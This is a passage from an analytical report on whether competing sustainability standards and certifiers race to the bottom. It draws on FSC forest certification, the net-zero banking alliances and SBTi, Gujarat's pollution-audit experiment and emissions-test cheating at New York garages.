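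FSC may be able to resist loosening its rules because its members include environmental groups, who hold a third of the votes and would be the first to object. Fischer and Lyon's models also predict that an environmental group will often keep or tighten its standard when an industry label enters the market. But evidence from the United States doesn't show how FSC behaves elsewhere. According to Depoorter and Marx, Cerutti and colleagues (2011) found less stringent FSC standards in Cameroon. The FSC-certified area there grew from 2006, when FSC issued its first certificates in the country, to mid-2009. Looser rules meant to attract firms could explain that growth, but so could demand from the EU, the leading export market for Cameroon's timber, and either could have occurred without a rival label.

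Ratcheting up means that the lenient label becomes stricter, so FSC's tightening doesn't confirm it. Dröge and colleagues note that earlier research, including Overdevest's, found some convergence between FSC and PEFC. If the gap narrowed while FSC was also getting stricter, then PEFC's schemes must have tightened faster. That would support the optimists, although important differences remain after more than 25 years of rivalry.

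### Certifier shopping under FSC's label

FSC's competing certifiers all issue the same label, so their approvals look identical to wood buyers. Isman measured how much the certifiers differ and how much clients care about the differences. She could do this only for FSC because PEFC does not publish its audit results.

She collected the audit reports of forests that had held an FSC certificate at some point between 2015 and 2019. The regions studied, which include the Americas and large parts of Asia, account for a third of FSC's certificates. The data cover 3,810 audits and 6,250 yearly decisions about whether to be certified and by whom. A survey in 24 languages added 387 quotes for certification fees, which averaged about $9,400 a year.

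When an auditor reports a major violation, the client must correct it, usually within three months, and pay for another visit. Many violations, such as missing protective clothing for loggers, are cheap to fix, but a few could require a company to give up part of its harvest. The certifier must suspend the certificate if there are five or more major violations in one audit. Auditors reported no major violations in three-quarters of the audits.

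The number of violations a certifier reports is a poor measure of its strictness, because it also depends on how well the certifier's clients manage their forests. Isman therefore estimated the expected number of violations in each forest from its size, type, country and other features. She also corrected for the possibility that managers with something to hide choose particular certifiers for reasons that the data don't show. She attributed the remaining differences between certifiers to their rigour, which multiplies the expected number of violations in her model.

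The most lenient certifier reports about a third as many violations as the strictest would in the same forest. In a forest where FSC's largest certifier would report two violations, the strictest would report about three and the most lenient about one.

Certifiers also report more violations when their audits are inspected. FSC's accreditation body inspected only 3% of audits, either by sending an inspector along or by having one check the forest afterwards. In those audits, certifiers reported 121% more violations than in comparable ones. With an inspection, the most lenient certifier in the example would report about 2.5 violations, more than the largest certifier would without one. We can't tell from the data whether certifiers are careless without an inspection or unusually zealous with one, but either way they are able to find more violations than they normally do.

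### What leniency is worth to a client

Isman modelled each year in three steps. Certifiers set their prices, forest managers decide whether to be certified and by whom, and the certifiers then carry out the audits. Managers can guess how strict each certifier will be. A certifier is stricter in regions and years in which it faces more inspections, and Isman used this variation to estimate how much strictness deters managers. If managers avoid a certifier where they expect it to be strict, after allowing for price and other differences, they are willing to pay for leniency.

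On average, a manager would pay about $4,100 more a year, over 40% of the average fee, for a certifier that overlooks roughly an extra 20% of the expected violations compared with its competitors. This estimate is less secure than the differences in rigour because it depends on a series of statistical corrections for how the accreditation body chooses whom to inspect.

But managers also value staying with their current certifier at about $3,500 a year, and they switched in only 3% of the yearly decisions. They mostly shop for a certifier when they first seek certification for a forest.

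These findings confirm that clients want lenient certifiers, which is the motive behind a race to the bottom, but they don't show that such a race took place. Isman treats each certifier's basic rigour as fixed, so her model cannot show whether competition made any of them more lenient. Clients also did not move to the lenient certifiers in large numbers. The three most lenient certifiers had a combined 35% of the market in 2015 and 34% in 2019. The strictest large certifier and the most lenient one each grew from 15% to 16%.

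Switching costs probably explain part of this stability. The accreditation body may also contribute, because it can suspend a certifier that is too lenient. Both certifiers it suspended between 2010 and 2020 are among the three that Isman ranks as most lenient, so it seems to be scrutinizing the right ones.

### Excluding the lenient certifiers

One remedy is to suspend the most lenient certifiers permanently, which Isman simulated for 2019. Isman measured improvement by the number of violations reported, because clients have to correct them. The second column of the table shows the change in reported violations due to stricter checks by the remaining certifiers, and the third shows the change due to some forests leaving FSC.

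| Certifiers excluded | Stricter checks | Forests leaving | Net change in violations reported | Change in number of certified forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | +62 | −48 | +2.5% | −5.9% |
| Two most lenient | +121 | −99 | +3.7% | −12.9% |
| Three most lenient | +145 | −117 | +4.9% | −15.1% |

The net effect is positive each time, but the forests that leave cancel about four-fifths of the gain. The typical certified forest earns only about $9,000 a year from FSC after fees and the cost of corrections, so a small change in costs or benefits can make certification unprofitable.

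Many of the forests that leave do so because they have lost their certifier. If the most lenient certifier instead became as strict as the next one, only 1.2% of forests would leave, although the net gain would also be smaller, at 0.7%. Raising the rigour of the three most lenient certifiers works better than excluding them, with fewer forests leaving and a net gain of 7.9% instead of 4.9%.

Isman also asked how strict FSC could be if it could set a minimum level of rigour directly. Raising the minimum increases the total improvement until the minimum reaches about 2.6 times its present level, when the total improvement is 12% higher than today. Beyond that, so many forests leave that the gain shrinks, and it disappears at about 3.5 times the present minimum. FSC could therefore be a good deal stricter with its certifiers than it was in 2019, but there is a limit to how strict it can be as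 long as membership is voluntary and buyers pay no more for the label.

The model counts every violation equally, whether it is a major breach of logging limits or a missing pair of safety boots, so a small increase in corrections could bring a large or trivial benefit to the forest. It also treats forests that leave FSC as making no further corrections. The loss of corrections would be smaller if some of those forests joined PEFC, whose members also face outside audits.

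PEFC affects the same calculation in a second way, because an owner who can switch to another label loses less by dropping FSC when audits get tougher. Standard shopping may therefore limit what FSC can do about certifier shopping, even if FSC never weakens its written rules.

Isman estimates that excluding the most lenient certifier would produce benefits worth about $23 million and cost forest managers and certifiers less than $1 million in total. Nearly all of the estimated benefit is based on what shoppers said in surveys they would pay for certified wood. People often overstate what they would pay, so the estimate of corrected violations is a better guide than the dollar figure.

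### What the labels change in the forest

The evidence so far concerns the labels' rules and audits, not their effects on forests. If the stricter label protects forests no better than the lenient one, an owner's choice between them matters less.

Dröge and colleagues compared the share of forest under each label with satellite measurements of tree loss in up to 122 countries from 2005 to 2019, controlling for population, income, corruption and the importance of farming and forestry to the economy. Contrary to their expectations, countries with more certified forest did not lose fewer trees, and FSC did no better than PEFC. A 10% increase in certified coverage was associated with an increase of less than 0.01% in tree loss from forestry.

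This doesn't mean certification is useless. Foresters in certified forests still cut trees, and satellites record a harvest as a loss even when the forest will grow back. Countries with large timber industries also tend to have more labels and more logging. And an improvement on the few percent of land that carries a label can easily fail to show up in a national average.

An older comparison did favour FSC, the stricter label. Damette and Delacote (2011) looked at 87 countries in 2005 and found less deforestation where FSC was more common, but no such pattern for PEFC. They relied on figures that governments report to the UN, which are easier to skew than satellite data and count logged land as forest if it is meant to grow back.

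Comparisons of individual forests can be biased because well-run forests may certify first. Suppose one owner has always logged carefully and gets a label at almost no cost, while a careless neighbour doesn't bother. The labelled forest will look better every year, although the label changed nothing. Researchers handle this by matching each certified forest with an uncertified one that was similar before certification and comparing what happened afterwards. The bias doesn't always favour certified forests. Isman cites some studies in which the forests that later certified were already better managed, and others in which they were no different or had been losing more trees.

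Once researchers match forests in this way, the results for FSC are mixed. Dröge and colleagues review these among others:

| Country | Effect of FSC certification |
|---|---|
| Chile | 13% less conversion of natural forest to plantations |
| Indonesia | Less forest loss around villages in certified concessions |
| Peru | 0.1% less forest loss in one of three regions; another study found no effect |
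| Cameroon | 0.03% less forest loss in one of four regions |
| Mexico | No effect on deforestation |
| Sweden | No effect on forest degradation, under either FSC or PEFC |

Chile's result is the largest, possibly because it measures something that FSC's rules directly forbid and satellites can detect. Many of the violations that auditors report concern workers' safety, insurance or talks with local communities, and correcting those would not reduce tree loss. Wildlife can also benefit without any change in tree cover. Zwerts and colleagues (2024) found more large mammals, including forest elephants and gorillas, in FSC-certified forests in Gabon and the Republic of Congo.

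Sweden is the best place to compare the labels because most of its FSC forest is also under PEFC. The lack of any effect from either label suggests that the rules require little beyond what Swedish companies already do, or that auditors don't enforce the rest. Campaigners favour both explanations. Greenpeace Nordic's *How Ikea Drives Destruction in the Boreal Forests* (2026) traced timber from clear-cuts on land owned by SCA, one of Sweden's largest forest companies, to sawmills linked to Ikea's shelves and bed frames. Official maps classed all of the logged areas it examined as "continuity forest", which has suited threatened species for so long that replanting cannot replace it. Greenpeace Nordic calls FSC's certification a "shield" for the company. Its investigators were looking for bad cases, so the report shows that such logging happens under the label but not how often.

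Researchers know much less about PEFC than about FSC, even though PEFC covers far more forest. Dröge and colleagues could not match forests across countries because neither label supplies precise maps of the land it certifies. With such maps, anyone could check by satellite whether a forest that moved from FSC to PEFC lost more trees afterwards.

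## Climate targets: did firms move to easier rules, and did strict bodies loosen theirs?

Forest labels have competed for about thirty years. Net-zero standards are much newer, and firms cannot yet use ISO's, so few companies have had a chance to switch from one standard to another. Banks and asset managers, however, have joined, left and rewritten several sets of net-zero rules since 2021, so their record is the best test so far of the first two claims in the race-to-the-bottom argument.

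### Race to Zero and the banks in 2022

Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, launched the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ) in April 2021. It grew to include seven alliances, each for one kind of financial firm, such as banks, insurers or asset managers. Each alliance wrote its own rules, which the UN's Race to Zero campaign reviewed against its criteria. BankTrack's *GFANZ ‘quiet quits’ the UN’s Race to Zero Campaign* (2022), a joint release by four campaign groups, quotes GFANZ's first progress report: "all GFANZ members must align with the Race to Zero criteria". Every alliance had to meet the same minimum, so a bank couldn't get into GFANZ through a lenient one.

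Race to Zero raised that minimum on 15 June 2022, requiring members to phase down and then phase out all unabated fossil fuels. The campaign told the Reuters journalists Jessop and Wilkes, among others, that in practice this meant "no new coal projects". The rule applied immediately to new members and from June 2023 to existing ones. The GFANZ leaders Bloomberg, Carney and Schapiro approved of the change, writing in *Statement on “No New Coal”* that there was no rationale for financing new coal.

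By September, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America were considering leaving GFANZ, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Banks may leave Mark Carney's climate group on legal risks* (2022). They worried that strict requirements would expose them to lawsuits. Some banks also worried about antitrust law, which restricts agreements among rivals to refuse certain customers. If a hundred banks promise the same body not to finance new coal mines, a prosecutor might call that a boycott, even though each bank could lawfully decide this alone.

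Capital Monitor reported that Race to Zero had received similar legal advice about its June wording. In mid-September, Race to Zero clarified that members could "independently find their own route" to decarbonisation (American Banker's *Pushback from U.S. banks softens GFANZ climate rules*). A few days later, Carney said that GFANZ members needed guidance but could not have "legally binding strictures" (BNN Bloomberg's *JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley signal doubts on Carney's climate group*). In October, Tracey McDermott, who chaired the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), wrote to its 119 members, saying that Race to Zero could not impose requirements on the alliance or its member banks.

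On 27 October 2022, GFANZ dropped its requirement that its alliances partner with Race to Zero. *Mark Carney-led grouping drops U.N. climate initiative requirement* (Binnie and Kerber, 2022) reported that the alliances were now "encouraged, but not required" to do so. GFANZ's *2022 Progress Report* (2022) describes the alliances as independent and says they will "take note" of advice from Race to Zero and several other bodies. GFANZ's press release of 27 October (GFANZ, 2022) did not mention the change.

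Race to Zero loosened its wording while large members were threatening to leave, roughly as the second claim predicts. But the change was smaller than it looked. The line about coal appeared only in an interpretation guide, and Capital Monitor found that the binding criteria did not mention coal projects, so part of the dispute was over a sentence that probably wasn't binding. The criteria kept the general commitment to phase out unabated fossil fuels, and the seven alliances remained partners of Race to Zero.

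These banks also had no lenient rival to join and were threatening simply to leave. A body that fears losing members may loosen its rules whether they would move to a rival or go without a standard. The usual remedy for standard shopping is a common minimum for all standards, but this can't help when firms can do without any standard. GFANZ's minimum held only as long as the umbrella body was willing to enforce it against its largest members.

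The banks' motive is harder to establish. GFANZ said it needed flexibility because its members work in highly regulated industries in 50 jurisdictions. Paddy McCully of the campaign group Reclaim Finance said GFANZ was giving in to Wall Street banks that did not want to cut their fossil-fuel finance. One way to tell is to check whether the banks adopted the coal rule on their own, since a bank that objected only to making a joint promise could have done so with little antitrust risk. BNN Bloomberg also reported that some GFANZ members thought the war in Ukraine had made the 1.5°C goal unreachable, which is an objection unrelated to antitrust.

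### Four banks that gave up on SBTi

The clearest candidate for standard shopping came in 2023, when HSBC and Société Générale stopped seeking SBTi's approval in January and Standard Chartered and ABN Amro followed in October. All four stayed in the NZBA, according to S&P Global. At the time, SBTi was preparing a standard for financial institutions with strict limits on fossil-fuel financing (ESG Today's *HSBC, Standard Chartered, other Major Banks Exit SBTi*). The banks preferred the NZBA's guidelines, which Euromoney's *SBTi* describes as written by banks for banks.

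This case has most of the evidence needed to accuse firms of shopping for lenient standards. Named firms gave up a strict option, under which they would have faced a specific rule, and kept an easier one. But this doesn't prove that they could have met SBTi's rule, which a bank with many clients in coal-dependent countries might have found unworkable. The easier option also had requirements. S&P Global says that the NZBA asked only for a broad commitment to carbon neutrality, but the NZBA's guidelines at the time said that banks "shall" set targets.

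Neither body loosened its rules in response. In April 2025, SBTi still required banks to align with 1.5°C (ESG Dive). The NZBA tightened its guidelines in 2024 by adding emissions from capital markets business, where a bank helps a client sell bonds or shares instead of lending to it (UNEP FI). The easier standard became somewhat stricter after the four banks chose to rely on it, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. But this is weak evidence that competition pushed standards up, because the alliance had always planned to review its guidelines at least every three years.

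### How the banking alliance ended

The NZBA had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to TerraDaily's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The six largest US banks left between late December 2024 and early January 2025, just after Donald Trump's election victory, and five large Canadian banks soon followed.

On 15 April 2025 the remaining members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance voted to loosen its rules. The new text only "recommended" that banks set targets, which had been mandatory. The temperature goal changed from 1.5°C to "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5" (Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*). The alliance's chair, Shargiil Bashir, said that 90% of members supported the reforms and that he hoped they would encourage more banks to join. He also told Reuters that the old rules did not reflect the slow pace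 of change in the real economy (excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*, 2025).

ABN AMRO's *NZBA loosens climate ambitions* said the new goal might let in banks from higher-emission countries such as China and India, or might only bring in less ambitious banks from countries where the alliance already had members. The distinction matters because the sorting argument depends on a lenient standard reaching firms that a strict one could not.

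The alliance didn't last long enough for anyone to find out. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left on the day of the vote and called the new guidelines "watered down". More large banks left over the summer. In August the steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance that any bank could use (Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025)). Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October, less than six months after loosening its rules. The guidance is still public, but nobody has to report against it, and Jessop (2025) quotes the campaign group ShareAction calling the vote a step "away from accountability".

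The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) weakened its requirements while it was losing members, partly in the hope of gaining new ones. But a search for easier rules is a poor explanation for the departures. The US and Canadian banks that left did not join an easier alliance, and if strict rules had driven them out, the looser rules should have slowed the losses.

Asset managers provide better evidence on this point. Their alliance, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock left. It relaunched in early 2026 without an explicit requirement to align portfolios with net zero by 2050 or to set interim targets. Only 12 of the 44 US members it had at the time of the suspension signed up again, according to Cyprus Mail's *Net zero investment group drops 2050 target after US political backlash* (2026). State Street and Wellington rejoined for their European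 businesses only. The rules were the same in both regions, so their strictness can't explain why these two firms accepted them in Europe but not in the United States. Political and legal pressure in the United States could explain the difference, as could stronger demand from European clients.

However, strictness can itself add legal risk, because a demanding joint pledge is more vulnerable to an antitrust complaint than a vague one. The relaunched initiative stresses that each member sets its targets independently, which suggests that the loosening was probably at least partly a legal defence.

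### Why SBTi became more flexible

SBTi's Version 2.0 is the most important case, because SBTi is the body its rivals would have to beat. Competition with ISO is a plausible explanation for Version 2.0's flexibility. SBTi began its revision in 2024, at about the same time as ISO announced its own net-zero standard, ISO 14060. SBTi was one of dozens of organisations that helped draft the ISO standard, according to BSI's *World's first net zero alignment standard opens for consultation* (2026). BSI, the UK's standards body, led the drafting with its Colombian counterpart. SBTi could have been preparing for a rival whose draft rules it already knew. It can't have been reacting to clients already lost to ISO 14060, because it published its final text six days before ISO opened its draft to the public.

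If so, one would expect SBTi to have loosened the rules on which ISO is more lenient, but it mostly did not. It kept its 2050 limit and its own validator, though ISO is more lenient on both, and dropped the compulsory net-zero target, which ISO requires. SBTi moved closer to a lenient ISO rule only by ending the cap on residual emissions and giving firms more freedom over which Scope 3 sources to include.

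This counts against the competition explanation without ruling it out. A company choosing between two standards may care about the total effort rather than individual clauses, in which case SBTi could match ISO by making different concessions. The timing is weak evidence either way. NewClimate Institute's *Second input for the update of the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2025) notes that SBTi, ISO and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol were all rewriting their rules at once, so similar changes may have a common cause.

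SBTi's explanation, that companies cannot fully control their supply chains, fits the changes to Scope 3 well but doesn't account for the optional net-zero target. Under the Scope 3 changes, companies can leave out some sources over which they lack influence (ESG Today's *SBTi Releases Finalized New Corporate Net Zero Standard*), and medium-sized companies in lower-income countries and all small companies need no near-term Scope 3 target.

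A wish to enrol more firms explains that better. SBTi described its second draft as a way to enable more companies to set targets, and its chief executive, David Kennedy, spoke of "a menu of options", according to ESG Today's *SBTi Proposes More Flexible Corporate Net Zero Standard*. Many companies had already shown that they didn't want a net-zero target. SBTi allowed companies to set near-term targets alone, and of the more than 11,000 companies with approved targets, only about 2,600 have an approved net-zero target. The other three-quarters or so have only near-term targets approved, and Version 2.0 made that practice official.

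Political backlash fits least well, at least as a direct cause. SBTi added a commitment to end revenue from unabated fossil fuels, which a body trying to avoid American critics of climate policy would be unlikely to do. But backlash could have contributed indirectly by making companies less willing to promise anything, so that SBTi had to ask for less to keep them.

Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard* reports that an SBTi spokesperson denied lowering the bar, and says the approach aims to encourage ambitious targets instead of conservative ones. The rule could have that effect. Suppose the furniture maker is sure it can cut its Scope 3 emissions by 15% and thinks it could manage 30% if its timber suppliers cooperate. If it would lose SBTi's approval for missing a target, it will promise 15%. If it only has to explain a miss, it may promise 30% and deliver 22%.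 But the same rule allows a less scrupulous firm to promise 30%, deliver 5% and blame its suppliers. Whether the rule raises or lowers actual cuts depends on how many firms of each kind there are and how well the examiner can tell them apart.

These explanations predict different things, some of which researchers could check once firms begin to use the new rules in 2027.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
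|---|---|
| Competition with ISO | SBTi loses most ground in countries where ISO allows a net-zero date after 2050 |
| Difficulty with Scope 3 | Firms that missed or dropped targets were on track for Scopes 1 and 2 but not for Scope 3 |
| Wish to enrol more firms | Most approvals under Version 2.0 go to firms that had no approved target before |
| Political backlash | US firms leave in large numbers, including firms that were meeting their targets |

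The test in the first row works because ISO's later dates would help firms in China and India, which aim for net zero by 2060 and 2070, but not firms in Britain. If submissions to SBTi fell equally in all three countries after ISO published its standard, the later dates would probably not be the reason.

The table tests what firms do, but SBTi's motives also matter. Minutes of its board and working groups would be more direct evidence of these, especially if they showed that staff had compared drafts with ISO's or estimated how many clients SBTi might lose. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether SBTi wanted to enrol more firms or to compete with ISO, because its subsidiary earns the same fee from a new client whether that client would otherwise have gone to ISO or to nobody.

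### One approval for very different firms

NewClimate Institute is more concerned with the result of SBTi's flexibility than with its cause. It fears that SBTi will become an initiative for mobilising as many companies as possible and will stop singling out the leaders. Hans (2026), who works at NewClimate and sits on SBTi's expert group on Scope 3, develops this argument in *The new SBTi Net Zero Standard raises the floor*. Hans thinks the duty to publish transition plans makes the minimum stricter, but objects that firms just above the minimum get the same approval as firms far above it.

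His example is Shein and H&M, which both have approval under the older standard. H&M aims to cut its emissions by 56% by 2030 and has committed to 100% renewable electricity across its supply chain. Shein has limited its renewable-energy commitment to its own operations, although about 95% of its emissions come from its value chain. Its 2030 target would allow emissions to more than double from their 2021 level.

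These cases show that SBTi approval was already a poor guide to ambition before Version 2.0. The wider choice of target types in Version 2.0 could make the problem worse.

The example also complicates the idea that a single strong standard solves standard shopping. H&M gets no extra credit from SBTi for doing more, much as a careful firm gets little credit when buyers can't tell how its label compares with others. Hans suggests a "gold standard" for the leaders, which SBTi or another body could run. If another body ran it, SBTi would face a stricter rival, which companies could choose if they wanted to stand out.

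### Is ISO 14060 a rival to SBTi?

SBTi's part in drafting ISO's standard suggests cooperation, and a company could use both sets of rules by having SBTi approve its targets and following ISO's standard for its transition plan and public claims. That would make the two complementary, as SBTi's chair says they are. *SBTi Corporate Standard v2.0*, by the consultancy Verco, describes the fit between them as uncertain.

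BSI wants ISO 14060 to be more than an entry-level standard. It says ISO 14060 will combine the best practice of SBTi and others into one comprehensive standard that markets and governments recognise. If a government wrote ISO's standard into its procurement rules, a company with a limited budget for climate paperwork would have less reason to pay for SBTi's approval as well.

The rivalry is clearer among the businesses that do the checking. SBTi reserves validation for its own subsidiary, while ISO lets each company choose its checker. Certification companies that cannot sell SBTi approvals could therefore sell checks against ISO 14060, and they would have a commercial reason to recommend it. These businesses can compete for the same clients even if SBTi and ISO sincerely regard their standards as complementary.

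European law limits this choice. The law firm Linklaters (2026) notes that an EU consumer-protection directive requires an independent expert to verify environmental claims about future performance, possibly including net-zero transition plans. Even though ISO would let a company use its own staff, one that advertises such a plan to European shoppers may have to hire an outside expert, and it could still choose which one.

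Banks now have a similar choice. ISO published a separate net-zero standard for financial institutions in June 2026. SBTi also has one, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's old guidance remains available. A bank that left the alliance in 2025 can use any of the three or none of them.

### Moves towards common rules

Some bodies have been moving closer together. The UN High-Level Expert Group built its 2022 recommendations on existing frameworks for net-zero pledges, and Race to Zero then built a call to action on those recommendations. The UNFCCC statement of May 2023 quotes the Secretary-General calling the recommendations "a how-to guide for credible, accountable net-zero pledges".

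A common reference helps outsiders notice when a standard falls short, but it doesn't oblige the standard-setter to act. The NZBA and the asset managers' initiative both loosened their rules after the Secretary-General asked voluntary initiatives to follow the recommendations.

In September 2025, ISO and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol announced a partnership to bring their emissions-accounting standards together, which ISO says will strengthen alignment and reduce fragmentation. Accounting rules matter for standard shopping because a target's strictness depends on how emissions are counted. If one method counts 100,000 tonnes at the furniture maker and another counts 80,000, the firm can make its emissions look a fifth smaller by changing methods. A single method removes that option, but it also removes the pressure of a competing method, so the effect on strictness will depend largely on whether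 the merged rules follow the stricter or the looser of the two in each case.

Carbon Measures, a coalition that includes the oil company ExxonMobil, looks like a move in the opposite direction. It launched in October 2025 to promote a carbon ledger system, in which each firm passes on a product's embodied emissions to its customer, much as it passes on costs. If a mine emits 0.2 tonnes in producing the coal and ore for a tonne of steel, and the steelworks emits 1.8 tonnes, the steelworks would pass on 2 tonnes to the carmaker. The ledger would count each tonne of emissions once. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the same tonne can appear in one firm's Scope 1 and in several others' Scope 3.

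Such a ledger could be stricter than current practice, because it requires data from actual suppliers, while many firms now use industry averages. It could also benefit oil companies. Most of the emissions from oil come from burning it, and an oil company reports these in its Scope 3. A ledger would assign them to whoever burns the fuel, and the oil company would pass on only the emissions from extracting and refining it.

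Carbon Measures is therefore a counter-example to the idea that accounting rules are converging. It is not yet part of a race to the bottom, because the coalition does not approve climate targets and companies can't go to it instead of SBTi. It would become part of one if companies used ledger figures to justify dropping their Scope 3 targets, or if the Greenhouse Gas Protocol weakened its Scope 3 rules to avoid losing companies.

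### How many firms use each standard

The available counts measure different things and can't show market shares.

| Rules | Users | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| SBTi | More than 11,000 | Companies with any approved target, including about 2,600 net-zero targets |
| Race to Zero | More than 11,000 in June 2023 | Members of partner networks, including cities and regions |
| ISO 14060 | None | ISO has not published the final standard |
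| UN recommendations | No count | The expert group does not approve targets |

The Race to Zero figure comes from the campaign's handbook (Race to Zero, 2023), written before the campaign began to wind down. Some companies probably appear in both large totals, because a firm can have SBTi approval and also belong to a Race to Zero network.

Companies that follow none of these rules are harder to count. In research that BSI published with the ISO draft, 83% of businesses in the G7 countries said they remained committed to net zero. The research doesn't show how many had an approved target, and BSI has an interest in showing demand for a new standard. About a third of the businesses wanted guidance on selecting and implementing standards, which suggests that many don't yet know the rules well enough to choose the easiest.

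Shein's and H&M's targets show how much targets can differ in quality under one standard, but SBTi and ISO targets can't be compared until companies publish targets under ISO's rules. The most useful comparison would be between similar firms in the same industry and country, because a simple average would also reflect which kinds of company each standard attracts.

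## Whether the trouble lies in rivalry or in who picks and pays the certifier

Every company that wants SBTi's approval has to use the same validator, while ISO's draft lets each company choose its own. On the third view of competing certifiers, this difference matters more than the number of certifiers. Several can coexist without harm if somebody enforces a common minimum and firms neither choose their certifiers nor pay them directly, because certifiers then have little reason to be lenient to win clients.

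The pessimists expect checks to weaken as the number of certifiers grows. Those who hold the third view expect this only where firms pick or pay their certifier. They also expect checks to become stricter if firms lose that choice, even if the number of certifiers stays the same. No one has yet tested either prediction well in climate work, but economists have tested both elsewhere.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

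Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the audit in four ways:

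- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without telling the plant or the auditor when they would come.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

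The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants, which showed how honestly auditors reported under that system.

The auditors were not very honest. For particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, they reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the engineers' readings put 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system.

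The best evidence for the third view comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from bringing in better auditors. It didn't come from reducing competition either, since 42 audit firms were active in the first year and the experiment closed none of them.

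Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. That estimate is fairly fragile because it depends a good deal on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

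The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator acted on them, so the third view requires an enforced minimum as well as independent certifiers.

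### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, pooled fees and repeat readings together, and their sample was too small to test how much each contributed. The result is therefore consistent with the view that the choice of auditor is the whole problem and that random assignment made the difference. It is also consistent with the view that auditors only need monitoring, in which case the engineers' repeat readings would have produced the same result even if plants had kept hiring whichever auditors they liked.

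There is some evidence on the individual parts, but none of it comes from randomisation. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system but did not jump under the old one. Auditors under the old system also seem to have reported more accurately after engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants. Similarly, Isman finds that FSC's certifiers report more violations when someone inspects their audits, even though the forest managers chose those certifiers.

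Higher pay on its own is a less likely explanation. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Before the experiment, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, which would not pay for taking the readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee without doing the work, or take a bribe. An auditor who faces checks but needs the plant to rehire him still gains from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This argument is plausible but rests on reasoning about incentives. A larger experiment could test it by giving some plants only the repeat readings and others only the assigned auditors.

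The setting also helped, because a plant in Gujarat risks closure if it fails to submit an audit. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. A forest owner or a company with a climate target, by contrast, can leave a certification scheme if it dislikes its assigned auditor.

### Vehicle tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. The driver picks the garage, and the state sets the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most garages make most of their money from repairs, and drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

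Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). They compared pass rates at garages with more and fewer rivals within 0.2 miles, allowing for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points on average. Since 7% of cars fail, this means that a little over one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail passes instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the effect faded after about the sixth.

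A higher pass rate could have innocent causes, such as shorter queues that give mechanics more time for repairs. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked where the effect appeared.

| Group | Effect of each extra rival on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000, with an easily manipulated test | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards, with a stricter test | About zero |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |
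| Established garages | +0.07 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garage | About zero |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's fleet | No increase |

The test reads a car's onboard computer. A mechanic can erase the fault codes, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the engine. The rules let older cars pass with two of these indicators unset and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes works better on older cars. Rivalry raised pass rates only for older cars, which is hard to explain except by cheating.

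The fleet garages, run by organizations such as city governments and utilities, matter most for the third view. They have no outside customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. So rivalry did harm where drivers could choose their garage, and a better test largely removed that harm.

The fixed fee made little difference because a garage could still win or lose the driver's repair business. In this market, who picks the garage matters more than who pays for the inspection. Assigning garages at random would help only if drivers also took their later repairs to a different garage.

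Rivalry may also account for only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York that estimated garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Those studies covered an older tailpipe test that was easier to cheat, so the figures are not directly comparable. A garage with no rival within 0.2 miles may also have several within a mile. Even so, most of the cheating would probably continue if half the garages in a neighbourhood closed.

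### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

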